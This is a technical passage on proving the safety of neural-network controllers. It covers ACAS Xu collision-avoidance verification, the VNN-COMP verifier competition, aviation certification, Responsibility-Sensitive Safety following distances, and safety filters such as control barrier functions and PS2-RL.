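2. Check the units. With x = 1, h₂ should be 0. Setting it to 0 lowers the sum to 1, which is too small. Changing x to −0.5 makes h₂ correct, but then h₁ should be 0 and the sum is too small again.
3. When repairs to a unit keep failing, split on it. Suppose h₂ is on. Then x ≤ 0 and h₂ = −x, which forces h₁ to be 0. The sum is −x, which is at most 1, so this case contains no counterexample.
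4. Suppose h₂ is off. Then x ≥ 0 and h₂ = 0, so the sum is x, which is again at most 1.

Both cases are closed, so the property holds. If the score for "clear of conflict" had been 0.8, the search would have found a real counterexample in step 3, such as x = −1, where the turn scores 1 and is not chosen.

Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula that simplex can handle quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex works in practice because it never has to check most combinations. In the example, one split was enough because fixing h₂ also fixed h₁.

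Newer tools save more splits by using better bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the approach behind the leading tool, which traps each neuron between straight lines. When z runs from −1 to 1, the output max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Applied to the two units, this gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

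and the proof is finished without any split. The simple bounds failed because they allowed both units to reach 1 at once, although that would require x to be 1 and −1. The lines keep track of x, so it cancels. If the result is still too loose, α,β-CROWN divides the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one, handling tens of thousands of them at a time on a graphics processor.

### A proven turn that comes too late

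Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The one they numbered φ₃ concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. For all inputs with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960

the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right))

The network must advise some turn. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for 42 of the networks. They left out three that are used when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

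The speeds and distances in φ₃ show how little such a proof can mean for safety. The aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Bak and Tran define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft without vertical separation coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The aircraft close from 1,800 feet to 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds, and in that time a strong turn moves the ownship about 12 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter that φ₃ describes ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The proof is correct, and the property is a sensible check that the network has learned something reasonable, but the safety of the encounter depended on much earlier decisions.

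A set of such properties can't close this gap, because each property concerns a single output. But the network makes a new decision every second, and each turn the aircraft makes changes the network's next inputs.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system avoids collisions under favourable conditions. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out each advisory immediately and exactly. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

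The networks accept a practically unlimited number of different inputs. Bak and Tran therefore round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision. This leaves a finite list of inputs, and a computer can simply run the network on each one. No neuron needs splitting, so the size and type of the network hardly matter. The search, which they call quantized state backreachability, starts from the collisions:

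1. Divide all collision states into small cells. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Combined with the five possible last advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, that made 1,267,200 cells.
2. Take a cell and the advisory in force, and run the aircraft's motion backwards for one second. Because the turn rate is constant during that second, the calculation gives the exact set of earlier states.
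3. Run the networks on every grid point in this earlier set. Keep a point only if a network would have issued that advisory there.
4. If no points remain, no encounter can end in this cell. If one remains at which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a path from outside the system's range to a collision. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with what remains.
5. Replay any such path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. If they don't, halve a grid spacing and search again.

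Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one. A proof of safety covers only the rounded system, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

### An encounter that the system made dangerous

The search found genuine collisions in less than a minute. In one, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots) and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second.

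| Time | Distance | New advisory | Ownship's turn so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | clear of conflict | 0° |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | weak right | 0° |
| 30 s | 31,859 ft | weak right (unchanged) | 34.5° |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | strong right | 70.5° |
| 58 s | 3,418 ft | weak right | 82.5° |
| 60 s | 1,299 ft | strong right | 85.5° |
| 61 s | 254 ft | near mid-air collision | 88.5° |

Given their starting positions and speeds, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. The advisories turned the ownship back into the intruder's path. No single advisory looks absurd, since a right turn away from a fast aircraft behind is often reasonable.

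Other counterexamples have different causes. In one, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably mean retraining. In another, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. Shortly before the collision, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship. Crossing that line switches θ between almost −π and almost π, so a tiny movement causes the largest possible jump in the network's input. Bak and Tran think this probably caused the collision.

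They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But few unmanned aircraft reach even the bottom of that range, about 590 knots. The guarantee fails at slightly lower speeds, as they found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

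Random testing would have been a poor substitute. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. A batch averaged 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude, but 0.07 with changing altitudes, so most batches of the second kind would contain none. After one batch without collisions, a tester could correctly claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate was below two in a million, but would not know that the ownship's turns caused some collisions.

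This also exposes a weakness in a common way of judging collision avoidance, which compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can prevent far more collisions than it causes and still steer some aircraft out of safe encounters into collisions. A specification that limits only the total collision rate permits this, while one that forbids ever turning a safe encounter into a collision does not.

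### What the result doesn't show about the real ACAS Xu

Researchers made the networks by compressing the lookup table of an early ACAS Xu prototype. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which the American standards body RTCA published as DO-386 in 2020, uses lookup tables and also gives vertical advice. Bak and Tran didn't analyse that system. They also didn't run their counterexamples through the prototype's original table, so the collisions could come from the table, the compression or the limited range.

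The result also doesn't give a rate of collisions in real traffic. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at roughly the speed of sound, and such an aircraft must rarely meet a 68-knot drone. Bak and Tran took their speed limits from the range of the networks' training data. If a manufacturer claimed a narrower operational design domain, some of the counterexamples would fall outside it, but safety within that domain would need its own proof. The encounter with the slow intruder suggests that excluding the fastest aircraft would not be enough to rule out collisions.

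Bak and Tran's method may be more useful to regulators than the collisions it found. A network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table whose entries the computer calculates when needed, and an outside body can check all the entries. An earlier study of a simplified system with smaller networks and fixed speeds needed 227 hours of processor time, while Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute.

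### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program solves it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition grew to 30 sets in 2026, when eleven teams entered thirteen programs.

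The ACAS Xu problems are now routine. Reluplex had needed anything from seconds to days for each, and it never finished some of them. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds, three programs solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Harder problems remain:

| Problem set | Trained numbers per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
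| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | not listed | 60 | 38 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The VGGNet16 network is about 10,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems let only a few pixels of one image change. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison, but their more complicated arithmetic makes them harder to bound. On traffic signs, all 36 solutions are counterexamples, so no program proved any property.

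Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, one. Vibecheck gave none and finished second. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Vibecheck in two months, directed by Stanley Bak and another researcher.

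Some wrong answers may go unnoticed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that no counterexample exists must be taken on trust unless it includes a proof that others can check. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The researchers who supplied those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose faulty programs. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

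Rounding errors can also lead verification programs to opposite answers about the same problem. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties proved and 16 broken, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 broken. The programs therefore disagreed on at least one problem, yet none of them lost points, probably because of how the rules treat a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The program that found it gets full credit, but the organisers don't count an opposing proof as wrong. An aviation authority would need to know which answer applies to the computer on board.

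### Verifying the network and the machine together

In closed-loop verification, small inaccuracies can grow at every step. Suppose a controller halves an error x at each step by adding u = −0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A program that bounds the controller and the machine separately uses only the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and not the fact that u depends on x. It therefore computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the new x. After ten steps its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The program can't prove that the system is safe, even though it is.

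Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tackle this by joining all the steps, with controller and machine alternating, into one large calculation. Their program, CLIPPER, replaces each curved part of the equations of motion with flat upper and lower bounds, much as α,β-CROWN does with neurons. It can then keep track of how the state depends on the starting state throughout the run. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of states at some moment, which can be in the middle of the run. In an experiment on two systems, this made the final set of reachable states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, using the same number of splits.

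On twelve standard problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. For the four that don't hold, it calculated the states the system can reach. None of the six programs compared could handle a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables over 50 steps, or a docking spacecraft with only four variables over 40 steps. The proofs also apply to versions of the equations that advance in fixed time steps, so they don't automatically cover what happens between steps.

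An ordinary network verifier can check a certificate's conditions without following the system through time. The function V that Zikelic describes is one such certificate. One set of VNN-COMP problems combines the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate in a single network, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs solved all twelve problems, and half of the certificates were faulty. Finding a good certificate is the difficult part, and it gets harder as systems grow.

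Sensor errors complicate these proofs further. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the error always takes the worst value within a stated limit. They apply this method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate its distance from the centre line. If the method shows that even the worst errors cause no failure, the aircraft is safe for every error within the limit. Somebody still has to show that the camera's errors stay within that limit in rain, at dusk and on a newly painted taxiway, which requires data as well as proof.

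### What aviation certification asks in addition

Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, which requires them to trace code to requirements and show that their tests have exercised it. A neural network can pass these checks too easily, because the code that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a few tests cover every line. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands of trained numbers, none of which traces to a requirement.

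Developers therefore have to extend the chain of requirements to the network and its data. For a collision-avoidance network, the chain would start with the aircraft, which must keep the risk of collision below a stated level throughout its operational design domain. This leads to requirements on the collision-avoidance system, such as its range and the advisories it can give. The slow ownship's collision despite an immediate turn looks like a failure at this level, because the range was too short for any advice to help. The system's requirements then lead to requirements on the network, such as φ₃. A requirement for similar advice on both sides of the line directly behind the ownship was missing.

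Next, developers must show that the training and test data cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges and rare combinations of conditions. This is unusually easy for ACAS Xu because the original table gives the intended answer for any state, so testers can generate as many examples as they like. It is harder for a network that reads camera images, which has no such table.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that connects these levels. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the developer sets requirements for the data, controls and records the training, and tests the trained model on data kept separate from training. The developer must verify the model again in the form that runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting it can change its outputs. Finally, tests of the complete system show whether it meets the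 top-level requirements. The closed-loop analysis by Bak and Tran would belong in this last stage.

Formal proofs can supply part of the evidence. Collins Aerospace contributed the VNN-COMP problems on aircraft parts, in which a network estimates how long a component will last. Some of the properties to be proved require that small sensor errors change the estimate only slightly, and others require that the estimate move in the right direction as a part wears. Several programs solved all 62 problems. But most of the properties apply only near particular data points, and forecasting maintenance is less demanding than commanding a turn. If a proof is to replace testing, the authority will also want evidence that the proving program is reliable, so the wrong answers at VNN-COMP are a practical concern.

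The rules for AI in aviation were still proposals at the end of 2025. That November, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, with comments due by February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were also drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Once published, the standard could give manufacturers a recognised way to show that they comply with the rules.

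The draft standard concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks fit that description because they learned from a table, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward, does not. EASA's 2024 guidance also left reinforcement learning for a later edition.

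## Driving behind a formal safe-distance rule

The collision-avoidance proofs were difficult because they had to follow a trained network's calculations. Engineers can avoid most of that work by placing a simple rule between the network and the brakes and proving properties of the rule instead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind for cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

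The Mobileye team wanted a proof because testing takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the team thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even 30 billion miles would be too few to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that takes three billion hours without a fatal accident, or 90 billion miles.

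### The following distance

For a car that follows another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake |
| a | the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that delay |
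| b_min | the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve after the delay |
| b_max | the hardest the front car will brake |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. The formula therefore compares where the two cars come to rest after an emergency stop.

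When the gap falls below d_min, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. At all other times, the rule does not restrict the learned policy.

### Why a car that obeys the rule never hits the one in front

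The proof first deals with a single emergency and then extends the result to a whole journey:

1. Assume the worst. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. Any milder behaviour leaves at least as large a gap at every moment.
2. Find the smallest gap. The front car now loses speed faster than the rear car ever does. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until the front car has stopped, and the gap keeps shrinking until both are at rest. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the very start or when both cars have stopped. The cars have not collided at the start, and d_min is the distance that prevents an overlap at the end.
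3. Extend this to the journey. Start at a moment when the gap is safe. If it stays safe for ever, there is no crash. Otherwise there is a first moment when it becomes too short, and steps 1 and 2 show that the proper response prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap before it moves. Either way the car is back at a safe moment, and the argument starts again.

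This is an induction in which each safe moment leads to the next. The proof doesn't refer to the policy, so a manufacturer can retrain the network without changing the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also checks the rule for following distance in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The mathematics is therefore sound, and any doubts must concern the premises.

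### Forty metres or thirteen

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The rear car can reliably brake at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

Distance before braking: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

Stopping distance from 21 m/s: 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 m

Front car's stopping distance: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

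d_min = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the designer assumes that the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², its stopping distance halves to 27.6 metres and d_min falls to 12.8 metres. The proof still holds. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses that the proof needs b_min to be smaller than b_max, but step 2 also holds when they are equal, because the rear car still never loses speed faster than the front car.

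Both distances are supported by a correct theorem, but they offer very different protection. Suppose the designer assumed braking at 8 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². If the car is following at 12.8 metres when the front car brakes hard, they collide about two seconds later at a closing speed of 39 km/h.

| Change to the 40.4-metre case | d_min |
|---|---|
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
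| Own braking at least 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Response time 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Designers have a reason to prefer the optimistic numbers, because shorter gaps let a lane carry more traffic. At this speed, a gap of 40.4 metres is about the two seconds that driving instructors recommend, while 12.8 metres is 0.64 seconds. With cars five metres long, a full lane carries about 1,600 vehicles an hour at the longer gap and 4,000 at the shorter one. Other drivers are also more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a long gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

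The rule's safety margin also depends on what b_min means. Hasuo defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, which is well below what the car can do on a dry road. Under that definition, the 40-metre rule leaves some braking in reserve and still works on a wet road that allows 5 m/s². If b_min is instead the car's hardest braking in good conditions, the rule leaves no reserve.

### Brakes and roads

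*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these premises. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the project. A car brakes through friction between its tyres and the road. On a level road, its deceleration can't exceed the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, so braking at 4 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.4 and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 0.8. A one-in-ten downhill slope lowers the limit by roughly 1 m/s². Turning through a bend uses some of the available friction, and hot or wet brakes reduce the braking force further.

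The front car's limit is just as uncertain, since its owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. In the example above, the formula gives 31 metres if both cars can brake at only 1 m/s², but 206 metres if only the follower is on ice.

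At 25 m/s, the calculated safe distance is 1.4 metres for a car with excellent brakes following one that brakes poorly, and 727 metres for a car on ice following one with no limit on its braking. Nobody would accept a car that stayed 727 metres back on a dry summer road, so a single worst-case distance for all conditions is useless.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s. The car would stop well short of the lorry's final position, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car closes 0.75 metres during its response time, and another 1.1 metres before it slows to the lorry's speed. It must therefore start about 1.9 metres behind the lorry to avoid hitting it while both are still moving. The original proof excludes this case by requiring b_min to be below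 b_max, but the guarantee no longer holds if a programmer copies the formula without that condition.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph. Each has narrow limits on braking and its own proof. The car then has to recognise which domain it is in, and all the uncertainty moves into that choice. They concede that this can look like shuffling the uncertainty around, but it lets engineers test a car's braking in the worst conditions each small domain allows.

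### What the car can measure

The formula takes the gap and both speeds as inputs, and in a modern car these usually come from neural networks that process camera, radar or lidar data. If the car overestimates every gap by 10%, it starts its proper response when the true gap is 36.7 metres instead of 40.4, and the theorem no longer applies.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with redundancy. If two sensing systems fail independently, they fail together far less often than either fails alone. The team argues that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could therefore support a target of one fatality per billion hours. The argument depends largely on the failures being independent, but heavy snow can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time. Koopman and colleagues add that any run of readings could be wrong by chance, and a car must act before it can collect enough readings to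 make that chance negligible.

Newer work makes the sensing assumption part of the theorem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", which lists the true states that each sensor reading could correspond to. The controller acts on the riskiest of them. If a reading of 42 metres could mean anything from 38 to 46, the car behaves as if the gap were 38. The proof holds as long as the true state is always among those the contract lists for the reading.

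A car that the network fails to detect is a harder problem, because there is no reading to correct. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats such misses as random events and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Many published guarantees do not address missed detections. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of computer-controlled physical systems, finds that only a small share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees concern perception, while assumptions about the model dominate.

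### Other drivers, blame and harm

No rule can keep a car out of every crash. On a motorway with cars on all sides, the car in the middle can do nothing if its neighbours close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. They set a different goal, which is that the car never causes a crash, and base it on five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
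- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

RSS turns these into formulas for sideways gaps, junctions and oncoming traffic, similar to the one for following distance. If every road user complied, there would be no collisions. The guarantees in *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on braking systems for human drivers, depend on the same condition.

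The fifth rule matters when another driver doesn't comply. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 20 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s². A follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² after half a second hits it at a closing speed of 42 km/h, and under RSS the driver who cut in is at fault. But if the follower can brake at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of only 12.8 metres to stop in time, and the fifth rule obliges it to do so.

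This focus on blame suits manufacturers. Hasuo points out that unclear liability burdens companies that want to sell automated cars, and that RSS offers them a boundary by treating a car that kept the rules as not responsible. That boundary may matter less to the injured person, and it doesn't always match the harm done. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a car departs from its proper response in a way that helps someone else.

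RSS deliberately doesn't require a front car to speed up to soften a rear-end crash, although doing so could sometimes help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a duty could contradict the duty to brake for the next car ahead. Without the duty to speed up, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation fast and the proof by induction valid, which is part of the reason they left the duty out.

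Other objections concern the specification. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS's boundary between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so a theorem cannot determine it. *CRA* (2026) observes that robust safety methods usually start from a fixed requirement, such as a distance, and proposes a continuous risk score that also depends on the kind of object, its motion and the planned route. Such a score may describe danger better, but it lacks the sharp line between safe and unsafe on which the RSS proof depends. To assess harm, a regulator will need crash data as well as the theorem.

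### From a following distance to a safety filter

RSS is a safety filter. Hasuo maps it onto an older design, the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives for speed and comfort, a simple one keeps the car safe, and a switch gives control to the simple one when the safety condition is about to fail. The conflict monitor at a traffic signal has a similar structure, with flashing red as its simple controller.

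A general filter needs a set of safe states that is control-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the machine inside it. For the following car, this can be the set of states from which braking still avoids a crash. That set is smaller than the set of states in which no crash has happened. For example, a car five metres behind another at 20 m/s has not crashed, but it has no safe action left if the front car brakes hard.

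The filter also needs a backup policy that keeps the machine inside the set, such as braking. It can then leave the learned policy alone until an action would lead out of the set. A simple shield blocks that action and substitutes a safe one. Other filters make the smallest correction that will do:

u = the permitted action closest to π(x)

A control barrier function is a common way to define what is permitted. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the invariant set and zero on its edge. The filter allows only actions for which

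dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant, or more generally an increasing function of h. Near the edge h is small, so the machine may approach only slowly, and on the edge it may not move outwards at all.

Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so let h be the gap minus v²/(2b). If u is its acceleration, the condition becomes

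u ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

With v = 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 50 metres. At a gap of 80 metres the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 60 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 metres it must brake at the full 4 m/s². If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged at 80 metres and changes it to −2 m/s² at 60 metres.

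Finding h is hard for more complicated machines, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it, and that network must then be verified. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify this verification as the main bottleneck, because the computation it requires grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. They bound the network's output above and below with linear functions, as the aviation tools do, and extend the method to the network's slopes, which determine dh/dt.

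Engineers often worry that a filter will make a policy worse at its job. A policy that doesn't know about the filter may keep trying forbidden actions, making the machine jerk between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss of performance is avoidable in principle. If every action in training passes through a perfect filter, a learning algorithm that normally converges will still converge, and the policy with its filter can come as close as required to the best safe policy.

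Their perfect filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible invariant set. A real filter usually knows only part of that set. In the driving example, a filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² on a road that allows 8 m/s² forbids many safe gaps, and the policy cannot use those gaps however long it trains.

### Learning the backup policy in PS2-RL

The standard way to compute the largest invariant set divides the state space into a grid. With ten state variables and 100 values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ cells. Yun and colleagues avoid the grid with their method, PS2-RL, the source of the lane-keeping filter described earlier. It works as follows:

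1. Prove that a simple controller can keep the machine inside a small region around steady motion, such as driving along the centre of the lane at 5 m/s.
2. Train a backup policy that steers the machine into this region from elsewhere. It earns a reward only if it arrives without an unsafe moment, and a larger one if it arrives sooner.
3. During operation, simulate the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the proven region, the current state belongs to the invariant set.
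4. Work out how each possible action would change the safety margins along that simulated run. Exclude the actions that would reduce them too fast, and choose the remaining action closest to the one the main policy wanted.
5. Train the main policy with this filter in place.

Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the simulated run is itself the evidence that a safe way out exists. If training produces a poor backup policy, fewer runs reach the proven region, so the invariant set is smaller and the filter more cautious, but the guarantee still holds within that set.

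A better backup policy gives the main policy more room. In the lane-keeping task, replacing a hand-designed backup with a learned one cut the typical sideways error from 0.97 metres to 0.53, with every episode safe in both cases. The drone's loop beneath a ceiling is harder, with ten state variables. The loop rises to 3.5 metres and the ceiling is at 3. The four methods below kept all 10,000 episodes safe:

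| Method | Typical position error |
|---|---|
| PS2-RL with the learned backup | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding, which also simulates a backup | 1.99 m |
| A conventional barrier function | 3.71 m |

The filter took little time. The drone's controller needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor when there was only a ceiling, and 0.82 milliseconds after the researchers added two walls.

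Yun and colleagues then removed the filter from the trained drone policy, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero because the policy had learned to rely on the filter. When they instead trained a policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger. A manufacturer who trains with the filter gets better performance but has to treat the filter as a part that must never fail.

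The PS2-RL theorem assumes known, deterministic equations of motion, a start inside the invariant set, and a controller that updates fast enough for its checks to cover the time between decisions. RSS is less restrictive in one respect, since it covers every front car that brakes within the limit, whereas the PS2-RL theorem allows for no disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The experiments were all simulations with perfect knowledge of the state, and Yun and colleagues list uncertain motion, camera-based constraints and real hardware as future work.

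*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows how the guarantee weakens as less is known about the machine. Its shield allows an action only if the backup policy could afterwards keep the risk of a violation below a small limit. If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities between states, the risk stays below the limit from the first day of training. If the program estimates those probabilities from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. If it learns the risk directly, without a model, the guarantee is only that the estimate eventually converges, which gives little assurance of safety during training. These results apply to problems with a finite number of states. For larger problems, the guarantee depends on a learned model being well calibrated.

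Probabilistic shields are less conservative than worst-case shields, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns that their weaker guarantee is unintuitive and may erode users' trust.

### Filters that nobody can read

A driver or accident investigator can check the RSS distance with a calculator. Most filters are harder to check by hand. The PS2-RL filter for the drone simulates a neural network and then solves a problem with 110 inequalities at each decision. Its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone following those steps, but they don't usefully explain why the filter rejected an action. Shields computed by formal methods are often lookup tables with thousands of entries, each listing the allowed actions for one state but not the reasons.

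Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with small decision trees. Their program first calculates the risk of every action in every state, assuming the machine takes the safest available actions afterwards. It then sorts states into four groups. In a safe state every action is acceptable, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state no action is acceptable, although no violation has happened yet. In an unsafe state a violation has already happened.

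One tree shows which group the current state belongs to, and a second shows which actions the shield allows in that group. If the user asks about a forbidden action, the program draws the sequences of events that could follow it. In one example, an obstacle is four metres ahead and the user asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies distances from 3 to 10 metres as critical, and the second shows that the shield allows only braking when the distance is below 5 metres. The drawing shows that if the car keeps its speed now, it will hit the obstacle within a few steps even if it brakes afterwards.

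The researchers tested the method on a simulated motorway with two or three lanes, and on an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing. They measured a tree's size by its number of nodes, counting both questions and answers.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
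| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
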